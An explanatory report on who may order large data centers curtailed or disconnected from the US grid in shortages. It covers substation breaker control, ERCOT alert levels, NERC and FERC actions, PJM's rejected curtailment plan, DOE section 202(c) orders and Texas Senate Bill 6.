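# Grid operators' power to curtail or disconnect large data centers

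## How a data center is connected to the grid and who controls the switches

Data centers, which house the servers behind websites, cloud software and artificial intelligence, are now among the largest single users of electricity. When a region runs short of power or a failed line endangers the grid, someone has to decide which customers lose supply. Laws, market rules and connection contracts divide that decision among several bodies, and those who may order a disconnection often can't open the switch themselves. This report covers who may order a specific data center off the grid, how fast its draw falls to zero, and how that affects everyone else.

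Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) puts the biggest single sites above a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, or MW), more than utilities had ever seen one customer draw. It also cites a prediction that data centers will take 12% of US electric load in 2028, up from 4% in 2024. Engineers call such a site a "large load". The main Texas rules apply the term to sites of 75 MW or more, and other places use different thresholds.

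### Megawatts, frequency and voltage

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and measures the rate at which a customer uses electricity at a given moment. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, estimates in its *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2026) that 1 MW is enough for about 250 residential customers at peak hours. At that rate, a data center drawing 260 MW uses as much power as 65,000 homes, or a city of roughly 160,000 people. Many planned sites are larger. Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Large Loads*, expect most of the growth in US demand over the next five years to come from data centers, factories and hydrogen plants of 500 MW to 1,500 MW each.

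Some of that power goes to cooling, lighting and conversion losses instead of servers. Meier and colleagues cite an industry average of 1.56 units of electricity at the meter for each unit the computing equipment uses. At that ratio, a 260 MW site can supply about 167 MW to its computing equipment. Google reports a ratio of 1.09 for its own sites, which would raise that figure to nearly 240 MW.

Power lines store almost no energy, so power plants have to produce what customers draw, second by second. The grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. In North America, the current alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz, or Hz), in step with the spinning generators that produce much of it. If customers draw more than the plants produce, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning rotors, which slow down, and frequency falls across the whole grid at once. If a large customer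 suddenly stops drawing power, the rotors speed up and frequency rises. Utility Dive reported that frequency reached about 60.11 Hz after one disturbance in Texas.

Even a small drop in frequency matters because grid operators work within very narrow margins. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Load Shed Protocols for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region* (2022) sets out what happens as frequency falls. At 59.3 Hz, relays disconnect at least 5% of the load in each utility area, with no human decision, to prevent the whole system from collapsing. The total disconnected must reach 15% by 58.9 Hz and 25% by 58.5 Hz. Reaching the first step would take the sudden loss of about 6,265 MW of generation, so it is rare.

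Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through the wires, and unlike frequency it varies from place to place. CenterPoint Energy, the utility that owns the wires around Houston, keeps the voltage on its 138,000-volt lines within 5% of that level in normal conditions and lets it fall by up to 8% in an emergency, according to its *Specification for Customer-Owned Substation Design* (2026). A short circuit on a nearby line can pull the voltage down much further for a fraction of a second. Computing equipment tolerates such dips badly. Staying connected through a dip is called ride-through, and whether a site does so matters a good deal to its neighbors.

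### From the transmission line to the servers

A large data center usually connects directly to the high-voltage transmission system through its own substation, whereas a house shares a low-capacity local line, called a distribution feeder, with its neighbors.

A utility can cut the site off at the substation. The substation contains circuit breakers, which are switches strong enough to interrupt the large current of a short circuit, and simpler disconnect switches that isolate equipment for maintenance. For sites of 75 MW or more, CenterPoint requires one of two layouts. The more common is a "ring bus", a closed loop of breakers with each incoming line and each of the site's transformers connected between two of them. Opening the breakers on either side of a transformer cuts its power, while current can still pass between the lines through the rest of the loop.

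The site's main transformers sit behind the breakers. In the typical design that Meier and colleagues describe, these transformers lower the voltage to between 11,000 and 15,000 volts for distribution around the buildings. The backup generators connect at this level. Smaller transformers then reduce the voltage to around 400 volts, and the current usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a cabinet of electronics and batteries that takes over the instant the grid supply fails. Finally, power supplies in the server racks convert the current to 54 volts of direct current.

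The batteries supply the site only until the backup generators take over, which must happen within minutes. Meier and colleagues give common battery run times of one to two minutes at the very large sites that cloud companies run, five minutes where many tenants share a building, and 10 to 15 minutes for financial customers. Once the generators are running, the site will not return to the grid immediately, because backup generators generally have a minimum run time of 20 to 30 minutes.

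Many AI training sites have no UPS for their servers. Instead, they save a snapshot of the training run at intervals, and if the power fails, they lose the work since the last snapshot and resume from there. Their operators have judged that batteries would cost more than the lost work. Opening a breaker might therefore stop a training run, while the users of a cloud data center might not notice the same cut.

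The owner of a piece of equipment along this path does not always control it. The table shows the arrangement for a large site on CenterPoint's 138,000-volt system. Other utilities often build and own the substation themselves.

| Part | Owner | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission line | Utility | Utility control room |
| Substation breakers between line and site | Customer | Utility control room, remotely |
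| Switches and transformers inside the site | Customer | Customer's staff or automatic protection |
| UPS and backup generators | Customer | Customer's staff or automatic controls |
| Servers | Customer or its tenants | Whoever runs the computing |

The arrangement in the second row is unusual because the customer pays for and owns the breakers, but CenterPoint must have control of every breaker and disconnect switch it needs to follow ERCOT's instructions. CenterPoint also requires access to the substation at all times.

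This is now a general rule in Texas. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2025) requires a large load on the transmission system to have breakers that can isolate it "without interrupting flow on the associated transmission lines". The transmission operator, the company responsible to ERCOT for that part of the grid, controls those breakers remotely. Steel mills, which are also large loads, objected to remote operation and tried more than once to strike it from the draft, without success. The rule depended on a companion measure, ERCOT's *Interconnection Requirements for Large Loads and Modeling Standards*, which the state commission approved on May 15, 2025, and most of which took effect on December 15, 2025.

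Data centers that share a connection with a power plant, known as co-located loads, come under a different clause. Their breakers must be able to disconnect the data center without also disconnecting the generators, because losing the generators would worsen a shortage. The plant's "qualified scheduling entity", the firm that handles its dealings with ERCOT, directs the remote control of these breakers. An order to disconnect a co-located site therefore passes through a commercial company, a step that directly connected sites don't have.

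A data center can disconnect from the grid without anyone giving an order. The customer's own equipment usually acts first, and it is set up to serve the customer's needs. Power Magazine describes a data center in the milliseconds after a fault as a fleet of protection devices, thousands on each campus, each with its own setting for when to separate from the supply. The Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data center reliability, likewise finds that many sites disconnect quickly during disturbances because their operators have programmed them to.

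### Who gives the order and who carries it out

A grid operator such as ERCOT balances supply and demand over a whole region, but it usually owns no wires or breakers, so it has to instruct others to cut load. In Texas, ERCOT instructs the transmission operators, of which there were 19 when the state commission reported in 2022. They must follow its instructions to cut load, and local distribution utilities must follow any reasonable instruction from their transmission operator.

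Staff in the utility's control room use SCADA, a remote monitoring and control system, to read meters and operate switches. If a switch has no remote control, a technician has to drive to it. Of the 19 Texas transmission operators, 18 could cut at least part of their load through SCADA, and one relied on sending people out.

California divides the work along similar lines. Utilities there lead on connecting new customers, and the state's grid operator, CAISO, mainly checks that the connections fit its plans and will not endanger the grid. The *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), drafted by CAISO and the utilities, would require monitoring equipment at each main transformer of a large site that streams readings to the utility. Where studies showed a need, the utility could also require a scheme that automatically reduces or disconnects part of the site's load. CAISO and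 the utilities have not yet decided which document would make these proposals binding.

NERC, which writes and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid, surveyed the industry and found that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computing sites. *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert NERC issued that May, tells grid operators and utilities to set up communication with these customers and to issue instructions by voice, SCADA or other means before an emergency develops. The need for such an instruction suggests that many control rooms had no working line to the data centers they served. The alert also asks for wiring diagrams that show whether the utility or the customer is responsible for each piece of equipment. Companies had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress, but NERC cannot penalize them for ignoring the advice.

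### Four ways of using less

People in the industry use "curtailment" loosely, which causes much confusion. Here, to curtail a site means to make the customer reduce its draw, partly or to zero, usually by instructing it to do so. The breaker stays closed, so a 260 MW data center told to reduce its draw to 60 MW might pause its training runs or start its generators, and keep its cooling and networks on grid power.

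Opening that breaker disconnects the site from the grid, so everything inside depends on the site's batteries and generators. Disconnection is surer than curtailment because it doesn't require the staff's cooperation, but it is much cruder because it cuts off all grid power.

Firm load shed is the involuntary disconnection of customers who pay for uninterrupted service, to keep the whole grid from collapsing. A utility is required to cut a certain number of megawatts, and it opens breakers until it reaches that amount. Utilities often rotate the outages so that no one group of customers goes without power for the whole event.

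ERCOT pays some large industrial sites to stand ready as a reserve and cut their demand when it calls on them. Signing up is voluntary, but a customer that has taken the payment must respond. Non-firm service is a related arrangement in which a customer gets its connection on terms that let the utility interrupt it before others.

### The three alert levels

In a shortage, grid operators use these tools in a rough order. Operators across North America declare an Energy Emergency Alert (EEA) at one of three levels. The triggers below are ERCOT's for 2026, which depend mostly on operating reserves, the spare capacity that can respond quickly if something else breaks. Before declaring an EEA, ERCOT starts extra plants and calls on some of its paid reductions.

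At level 1, reserves have dropped below 2,500 MW and ERCOT does not expect them to recover within 30 minutes. It looks for more supply, and can import up to 1,220 MW from neighboring grids and get up to 2,184 MW from power plants that can switch between the Texas grid and another. ERCOT does not order any customer's power cut at this level.

ERCOT declares Level 2 when reserves fall below 2,000 MW and are not expected to recover soon, or when frequency stays under 59.91 Hz for 15 minutes. It then tries to reduce demand by asking the public and government bodies to conserve and by calling on industrial sites that it pays as reserves, which can provide up to 1,000 MW. Utilities' own load management programs provide another 70 to 300 MW. Lowering the voltage slightly across the system, so that many appliances draw less power, saves 1,200 to 1,300 MW. Data centers probably contribute little to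 that last figure because, as Meier and colleagues explain, servers keep their power constant by drawing more current when the voltage drops.

Level 3 begins when reserves fall below 1,500 MW or when frequency drops below 59.8 Hz for any length of time. ERCOT then orders firm load shed, which it has done four times: 500 MW in December 1989, 1,000 MW in April 2006, 4,000 MW in February 2011, and 20,000 MW during the winter storm of February 2021.

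Even at that point, the utilities choose which customers to cut. ERCOT's order only assigns each transmission operator a share of the total, based on its past peak demand. CenterPoint's share in the state commission's 2022 report was 25.89%, so it would have to cut about 259 MW under a 1,000 MW order. Disconnecting one 260 MW data center would be enough. But utilities do most of their shedding on distribution feeders, which serve homes and shops. The Public Utility Commission of Texas found that they avoid cutting industrial sites on the transmission system, because a sudden loss of power at a refinery or chemical plant can be dangerous. A data center poses no such hazard but has the same kind of connection, so under this practice it could well keep running while 65,000 homes lost power instead. Texas Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, adds powers aimed specifically at large sites.

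## Who may order a cut during a power shortage in the United States

Texas has a statute on cutting off power to large sites. Elsewhere in the United States, the authority comes mostly from general laws that predate very large data centers. Federal reliability standards require utilities to cut load when the grid operator tells them to. States and utilities decide whose power is cut first, and in October 2026 federal regulators refused to let PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., make that decision for them. The US Secretary of Energy also has emergency authority, which the Department of Energy used several times in 2026 to let grid operators call on data centers' backup generators.

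### The duty to obey the grid operator

NERC's reliability standards, which Congress made enforceable in 2005, bind each company according to its role. A reliability coordinator oversees a wide area of the grid and has the final say on its safety. A balancing authority matches supply and demand. ERCOT and PJM each fill both roles in their regions.

Under the IRO-001 standard, the reliability coordinator must act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by issuing "operating instructions". Transmission operators, balancing authorities, power plant operators and distribution utilities must follow these instructions. A second standard, TOP-001, creates the same duty to follow instructions from the transmission operator and the balancing authority, which rank below the reliability coordinator. A company may refuse only if it physically can't carry out the instruction, or if doing so would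 break a safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirement. It must then tell whoever gave the instruction.

EOP-011 requires each transmission operator to keep an emergency plan that includes cutting load by hand, quickly enough to deal with the emergency. As far as possible, the plan must spare circuits that feed loads the grid itself depends on, such as the gas facilities that fuel power plants. It must also avoid relying on the circuits that relays disconnect automatically when frequency falls, because cutting a circuit that is already off doesn't reduce load any further. The federal standards do little more than this to rank customers, and they neither protect data centers as a class nor require operators to cut them first.

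An operating instruction can be as narrow as opening a particular breaker, so a reliability coordinator could in principle order the opening of the breaker that feeds a data center. It has little reason to do so in a regionwide shortage, because a megawatt saved in one place usually helps as much as one saved in another. It has more reason when a line is overloaded, because only customers on the far side of the line can relieve it, and one of them may be much larger than the rest.

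NERC standards require the utility to obey an order to cut load, but they do not bind the data center, which is a customer subject to its service contract and the utility's rules. Its staff do not violate any NERC standard if they ignore a request to reduce the site's draw. The utility can still open the breaker, so this gap matters far more for curtailment than for disconnection.

### Registering data centers with NERC

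Section 215(b) of the Federal Power Act gives FERC, the federal regulator of interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, jurisdiction over "all users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system" when it approves reliability standards. A data center connected to the transmission system is plainly a user, so the standards could cover it. But National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) explains that the standards have traditionally applied to those who plan and run the grid, and have treated load as something for them to manage.

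FERC moved to change this on July 16, 2026, by ordering NERC to file reliability standards for "computational loads", meaning data centers, cryptocurrency mines and similar sites, by December 31, along with rules for registering the companies responsible. NERC must also file a plan for further standards by March 1, 2027. NERC had already set a similar timetable, but FERC wanted more certainty than a voluntary schedule offered, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said the schedule was now "not optional", according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026).

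In April, NERC posted a first draft of the registration rules that would have created a "Computational Load Entity", covering sites that draw 20 MW or more, connect at 60,000 volts and contain more than 1 MW of computing equipment. After comments on the draft, NERC (2026) dropped that category and proposed two others, Computational Load Owner and Computational Load Operator, in a notice of August 19. *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026), a review by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, gives the new thresholds as 50 MW and 100,000 volts. At ERCOT's ratio of 250 homes per megawatt, that would raise the smallest site covered from the equivalent of 5,000 homes to 12,500. Having two categories presumably helps where one company owns the electrical equipment and another runs the site.

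On October 21, NERC asked FERC to approve the two categories (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Practice*, 2026). The first standards for these companies passed their final ballot the same month (Patel, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, 2026), and NERC sent FERC a further proposal in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). In early December the new rules were still proposals and did not yet bind any data center.

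Registration would bring a data center company under the standards, but would not by itself oblige it to cut its power use. The package NERC posted in August contained three new standards for computational loads and limited changes to two existing ones on connecting new facilities. It did not amend IRO-001 or TOP-001, which list the companies that must obey an operating instruction. Any duty for data centers to obey such instructions would therefore have to come from the new standards or the later phase of work.

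Section 215 doesn't allow NERC or FERC to enforce standards on "adequacy", which means whether a region has enough power plants to meet its demand. NERC could require a data center to operate in ways that keep the grid stable, but it probably couldn't require new sites to bring their own generation.

### The May 2026 alert

Until the new rules take effect, NERC can advise grid operators and utilities on how to deal with data centers, as it did in its May 2026 alert. In Essential Action 7, NERC advises them to contact data centers directly and give them instructions before an emergency develops. NERC's basic advice to data centers, in a September 2025 alert, was to comply with such instructions.

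The alert is a Level 3, the most serious kind NERC issues, but it required companies only to acknowledge it by May 11 and report their progress by August 3. It expressly "does not create a mandatory obligation" to take the seven actions, although NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) described them as actions that companies "must implement". The alert's wording takes precedence, and it rules out penalties for failing to act unless the failure also breaks an existing standard.

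NERC addressed the alert to six kinds of companies that plan and run the grid, not to data centers. Control room operators may phone a data center with an order under Action 7, but the data center faces no federal penalty for refusing. If the site has agreed in its contract to follow instructions, the utility can enforce the contract. Otherwise, the operators must rely on the site to comply voluntarily or disconnect it.

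### States and utilities choose the customers

Federal law splits the regulation of electricity roughly at the point of retail sale. FERC approves the rates and terms for interstate transmission and wholesale power. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), states and local regulators decide on retail service, which includes the terms on which a utility serves its customers.

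Most data centers buy their power at retail, even though they connect to the transmission system. Federal standards therefore govern the grid operator's order to cut a certain number of megawatts, while state rules govern which customers the utility cuts off. Where a state has no such rules, the utility has considerable freedom to choose. Texas utilities, for example, tend to spare industrial sites on the transmission system.

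The split also affects when a utility can refuse an instruction. If a state required its utilities to cut data centers before households, or barred them from doing so, a utility could cite that rule as a regulatory requirement under TOP-001. A grid operator that wanted cuts in a different order would have to persuade the state.

### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

PJM had strong reasons for trying to write into its own rules the order in which customers would be cut. A load forecast cited in FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) has PJM's peak demand growing by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30,000 MW of that. PJM secures supply in advance through capacity auctions, in which power plant owners commit to making their plants available in a future year. The last two auctions fell short, and the one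 held in July 2026 missed PJM's reliability requirement by 6,831 MW, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026), even though the price had reached its cap.

PJM also had no clear power to turn new customers away. Its independent market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may deny service to large loads it can't reliably supply, but FERC rejected the complaint on March 23, 2026. According to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026), FERC found that the monitor had not shown PJM would break any statute or regulation without that power. In June, FERC ordered PJM to explain within 30 days how it would ensure enough generation for new large loads. PJM (2026) replied in July that it had been working with its members on a framework for service when supply is inadequate.

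PJM filed the framework in August and called it the Interim Resource Adequacy Service. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* describes its main terms. The plan would have applied only to new sites of 50 MW or more that had not secured supply, through their own generation or otherwise, by June 1, 2027. In a shortage, these sites would have had to cut their use before PJM called on the customers it pays to reduce theirs ahead of an emergency. PJM would have paid the sites hourly, at half of a penalty rate from its existing programs, and companies could have waived the payment.

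PJM told Reuters that it has no authority to curtail individual sites, so it would have depended on utilities and state governments to carry out the cuts. The wording of the NERC standards does not require such a narrow view of PJM's powers, but that view fits the usual practice of letting utilities choose which customers to cut.

The plan had several advantages. Developers would have known the terms before connecting, and could have avoided being cut first by bringing their own supply. Households can't build power plants, and they have no say in whether a 500 MW campus is built on the same grid. Without a rule like this, people who added nothing to demand would share the blackouts with the customers whose arrival caused the shortage.

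The size of that shortage is less certain than the auction result suggests. PJM also planned a one-time purchase of new capacity to fill the gap, initially about 6,800 MW. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that by early November, utilities had lowered their forecasts of large-load growth so much that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase might be as small as 630 MW. A permanent ranking of customers would have depended on forecasts that changed this much within a few months, although PJM partly answered this objection by calling the service interim.

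### Why FERC said no

FERC rejected the curtailment plan on October 9, 2026, along with related rules on sites that bring their own new capacity. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, the objections to the curtailment plan were that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory.

FERC listed three jurisdictional problems, quoted in T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*. Several provisions placed obligations directly on new large loads, most of which are retail customers. Others appeared to "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". The hourly compensation also looked like a retail rate, which only a state can set.

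PJM's new service drew the objection about compensation even though PJM already pays retail customers to use less. The Supreme Court upheld FERC's authority over such payments in 2016, in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association*. But customers join those programs by choice, and state regulators can keep their customers out. The new service would have applied to any new large site without its own supply, whether or not the site or its state agreed. That lack of consent made it look like regulation of retail service.

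The discrimination ground comes from the Federal Power Act's ban on rates and terms that are "unduly discriminatory or preferential". The word "unduly" allows different treatment for customers whose situations really differ. PJM could argue that a new site without supply adds to the shortage in a way that an existing one doesn't. Yet the plan would have cut a new 50 MW site before an existing 500 MW site, although both draw from the same short supply and cutting the larger one would free ten times as much power.

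FERC's findings on jurisdiction were tentative. According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC rejected the parts of PJM's plan that appeared to be outside its jurisdiction and the parts that PJM had not shown to be just, reasonable and free of undue discrimination. PJM might fix the second problem with better evidence, but it can't give FERC authority over retail customers, so the jurisdictional objection is more serious.

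Commissioner David Rosner agreed with the result and wrote separately. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, he thinks data centers that serve no critical function should lose power before ordinary customers in an emergency. He wants state regulators to make "clear rules for which customers should be curtailed first" and PJM to be ready to work with them. This suggests that many states don't have such rules yet.

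Rosner would also cut data centers later than PJM's plan would have. He would wait until grid operators had exhausted voluntary demand response, the programs in which customers agree to use less power in exchange for payment. PJM's plan would have cut new large sites before calling on the programs it uses ahead of an emergency.

### What survived, and what PJM filed next

FERC accepted one part of the package, which defines a large load as a site of 50 MW or more and creates a registry of such sites. The registry started on October 12. Utilities must report each site's location, source of capacity, schedule for demand growth and other operating details. The registry does not give PJM authority to cut any customer's power, but a state that took up Rosner's suggestion would first need a list of the biggest customers and where they connect. PJM had planned from the start to share the data with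 states for that purpose.

PJM returned to FERC on November 16 with a different approach, in docket ER27-531. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM would study new large loads and new power plants together in a single 12-month process and add three new kinds of transmission service. Under these services, a site could connect sooner if it agreed to reduce its use in certain conditions. The filing responds to FERC's June orders, in which FERC asked about services for large loads "willing and able to limit" what they draw.

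The new plan has a stronger legal basis because it offers terms for transmission service, which FERC regulates, and a site accepts the risk of interruption in return for a faster connection. A site that chooses to wait for uninterrupted service keeps its ordinary place in a shortage, so the plan doesn't settle the order of cuts among customers who haven't accepted that risk. PJM has asked for a ruling within 120 days and wants the new services to take effect on March 16, 2027.

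### Emergency orders under section 202(c)

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, lets the Secretary of Energy act in an emergency without a state's agreement. It applies in wartime, or when a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes" create an emergency. The Secretary may then order temporary connections between facilities and "such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" as will best meet the emergency. The Secretary can issue the order without notice or a hearing.

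All four of those nouns describe supplying electricity. Congress did not mention consumption or disconnection, and a power to require delivery does not obviously include a power to forbid it. An order that only told a data center to stop using electricity would therefore have a weak legal basis.

An order addressed to the utility would be easier to defend. In a shortage, a utility can't deliver more electricity to one place without delivering less to another, so an order to supply hospitals and homes would require it to cut someone else. The Secretary could argue that deciding where electricity goes is part of ordering its "delivery". The opposing argument is that this would turn authority over supply into authority to ration retail customers, which the Act otherwise leaves to the states. The wording alone doesn't settle the question.

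An order to run a generator raises no such difficulty, because "generation" is in the text. It can also have much the same effect as an order to stop consuming, and the department has issued orders of this kind. If a 260 MW data center runs entirely on its own generators, the grid has 260 MW more for everyone else, just as if the utility had disconnected the site.

The Department of Energy issued the first of these orders in 2026 on January 24, during Winter Storm Fern, after ERCOT applied for it. According to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), the order allowed ERCOT to direct backup generators at data centers and other large customers to run. ERCOT could do so only as a last resort before declaring level 3 of an Energy Emergency Alert, or during level 3. The department amended the order the next day, and it expired just before midnight on January 27. The department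 granted a request for rehearing on February 4, after the order had expired. The department's announcement of the order, *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid* (2026), put the country's unused backup generation at more than 35,000 MW, about five times the shortfall in PJM's July auction.

Two more orders followed on January 26, one for PJM and one for Duke Energy's two utilities in the Carolinas. Both were meant to prevent blackouts after the storm, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Orders to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026). PJM's ran until January 31 and Duke's until January 30. Earlier orders during the same storm had required PJM and Duke to run specified plants regardless of limits in environmental permits or state law. Such limits also affect backup generators, many of which burn diesel and have permits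 that restrict their hours. Section 202(c) protects a company that breaks an environmental rule to comply with an order. An order that may conflict with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it.

The October order to PJM, number 202-26-50, was prompted by unusually warm weather while power plants and lines were out of service for planned maintenance. From October 13 to 16, the order specified which plants had to run and let PJM decide how much they had to produce and when. According to T&D World, it also let PJM call on backup generation as a last resort before declaring level 3.

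The order took effect four days after FERC had rejected PJM's curtailment plan, and while in force it gave PJM much of what FERC had refused. If PJM had fully used this permission before level 3, when firm load shed begins, data centers would have left the grid while households still had power. Unlike PJM's plan, the order depended on whether a site had generators, not on when it was built or whether it had secured supply. It also expired within the week, whereas PJM wanted a standing rule that companies could plan around.

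It is much less clear whether any data center had to act. The department announced the January orders as they took effect, before anyone could know how much they would be used, and its announcements do not name any site that an operator called on. T&D World's account of the October order does not name one either. Tom's Hardware says that data centers in PJM's territory "have been curtailed before", under an order issued during hot weather in May 2026. But it gives no site or amount, and it then describes only permission to call on sites with backup generators. The 2026 orders show that the department will authorize this step, but they are poor evidence of how well it works.

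The January and October orders also leave open what would happen if a site refused. They gave authority to grid operators, which would have had to pass any instruction on to the site, probably through its utility. If a data center declined to start its generators, the question would arise whether section 202(c) binds a retail customer at all. The utility might still be able to disconnect the site under its ordinary duty to shed load at level 3, and the site would then need its generators anyway.

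The table lists who can give orders in a shortage. It omits the Texas statute and any contracts in which a site has agreed to be interrupted.

| Who gives the order | What they can order | Who must act | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid operator, under NERC standards | A cut of so many megawatts, or the opening of a particular breaker | Utilities | A threat to the grid; firm load shed comes at EEA level 3 |
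| Grid operator or utility, under Action 7 of the May alert | A reduction in draw | The data center, but with no federal penalty for refusing | An approaching emergency |
| Utility | Disconnection of the customers it selects | Its own control room and crews | The grid operator's instruction, or trouble on its own lines |
| State regulator | An order of priority among customers | Utilities | None; the state makes the rule in advance |
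| Secretary of Energy, under section 202(c) | Generation and delivery of power, including the use of backup generators | Grid operators and power suppliers; less certainly, data centers | An emergency that the Secretary has declared |

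## What Texas law lets the grid operator and utilities do

A state legislature can decide which retail customers lose power, a decision FERC would not let PJM make. Texas lawmakers passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025, by 31 votes to 0 in the Senate and 103 to 25 in the House, and it took effect that June. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) traces the bill to ERCOT's forecast that demand would grow by 130,000 to 150,000 MW by 2030, on a grid that had peaked at 86,000 MW in 2024.

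The law that the Texas Legislature enacted contains four ways to get a large site to draw less power. Three are compulsory, and the fourth is a service that pays customers who choose to join. Section numbers refer to the Texas Utilities Code, and "the commission" is the Public Utility Commission of Texas.

| Section | Who orders | Who acts | Trigger | Sites covered | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
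| 39.170(a) | ERCOT orders a total; the utility chooses the site | Utility, with the customer where feasible | Firm load shed | Transmission-voltage customers connected after December 31, 2025, with two exceptions | None provided for |
| 37.0561(e) | ERCOT, through the utility | Customer, by running its generators or curtailing | ERCOT has used up its market services | New or expanded sites above 75 MW with backup for at least half their demand | None provided for |
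| 39.169 | ERCOT, under conditions the commission sets | Customer and power plant | An actual or expected emergency | New sites above 75 MW that share a meter with an existing power plant | None in the Goodnight Wind order |
| 39.170(b) | ERCOT | Customers that have signed up | An expected emergency, with 24 hours' notice | Sites of 75 MW or more | Yes, by competitive offer |

### Cutting new sites during firm load shed

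Utility Dive's *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (2026) describes Senate Bill 6 as giving ERCOT the authority to disconnect data centers during grid emergencies. The enacted text is less direct and does not contain the word "disconnect". Section 39.170(a) requires the commission to have ERCOT ensure that each utility develops a protocol "to allow the load to be curtailed during firm load shed". The utility must also have any necessary equipment in place before it connects the customer.

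The chain of command is unchanged, and the utility still chooses whose power to cut, but a utility serving a new site on the transmission system must now have a working way to disconnect it. ERCOT's rule on remotely controlled breakers provides for the equipment. The utility must confer with the customer "to the extent feasible" to allow an orderly shutdown, but nothing in the section lets the customer refuse.

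This clause applies to any "transmission-voltage customer", whatever its size, not just to those above the 75 MW threshold that people usually associate with Senate Bill 6. It therefore covers a 40 MW data center with its own substation on a 138,000-volt line, but not one supplied by distribution feeders. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) read the bill the same way in slides that October, which apply the 75 MW threshold to the paid service and the load-shed duty to transmission-voltage loads.

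The Act exempts two kinds of customer from the protocol: the "critical load industrial customer", broadly a plant where losing power would endanger people, and gas facilities that the state has designated as critical. Texas utilities habitually spare industrial sites on the transmission system. Because the Act already exempts these plants, utilities have much less reason to spare data centers on the same system.

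Section 39.170(a) requires the ability to cut power to a site but does not specify whether that site must be cut before other customers. A utility with a good protocol for cutting power to a 260 MW data center could still leave it running and rotate outages through the suburbs. The Texas legislature had the power to impose a fixed order of cuts like the one PJM wanted, but it did not.

The section also applies to cooperatives and city-owned utilities. Most of the chapter does not, so lawmakers added this section and the one on co-location to a list of provisions that do. Without that change, a developer could have avoided the protocol by building in a rural cooperative's territory.

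### Calling on backup generators

Section 37.0561(e) lets ERCOT act before any household loses power. A large site must tell its utility about its backup generators, and the utility passes the information to ERCOT. ERCOT sets a threshold, before or during an Energy Emergency Alert, at which it may warn these sites that an order could follow. Once it has deployed all available market services, ERCOT may direct the utility to require the site to either run its generators or curtail.

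ERCOT can hold back one kind of market service, the reserves that respond automatically when frequency falls. It needs them in case a large power plant fails while the grid is already short of power.

This sequence puts the mandatory cut after the voluntary, paid ones. FERC Commissioner David Rosner favored the same sequence for PJM. But the Texas provision uses the word "may", so ERCOT doesn't have to call on data centers' generators before it orders firm load shed.

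Backup generation meets the definition only if the generators cannot export power to the ERCOT grid and can together serve at least 50% of the site's demand. A 260 MW data center meets this test with 130 MW of generators. If it has only 129 MW, the power to order it to "deploy or curtail" seems not to apply, because the clause is about customers that have qualifying generators. This gives a developer near the threshold an incentive to buy slightly less backup. The test makes more sense from the grid's side, since a site that can run half its load on its own generators loses less from an order than one that would have to shut down.

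The definition also excludes generators that can export power to the grid, so a campus with a gas plant that sometimes sells power to the grid would have to come under another rule.

The Act expressly does not authorize anyone to violate an emissions limit or other environmental regulation. A site whose generators had used up their permitted hours would have to curtail instead. In this respect the Act is weaker than a federal order under section 202(c), which shields companies from such limits.

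Customers receive no payment for these cuts. When ERCOT orders demand off the grid, the market price can fall just when electricity is scarcest. ERCOT corrects for this with a price adjustment, which must treat the cuts as firm load shed, so that power plants keep receiving a price that reflects the shortage.

### Paying for reductions a day ahead

Under section 39.170(b), ERCOT must develop a service to buy demand reductions competitively from sites of 75 MW or more when it expects an emergency. ERCOT must give at least 24 hours' notice, and a site called on to reduce demand must keep it reduced until the alert ends or ERCOT can safely let it rise again.

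A day's notice works for a forecast winter storm or heat wave, but it is useless when two power plants shut down unexpectedly.

The Act excludes from the service any customer that already cuts its use when wholesale prices rise or that takes part in another reliability service. The aim is evidently to avoid paying for reductions that would have happened anyway. But the rule also excludes many of the sites with the most practice at cutting their use, such as bitcoin mines, which often switch off when power is expensive.

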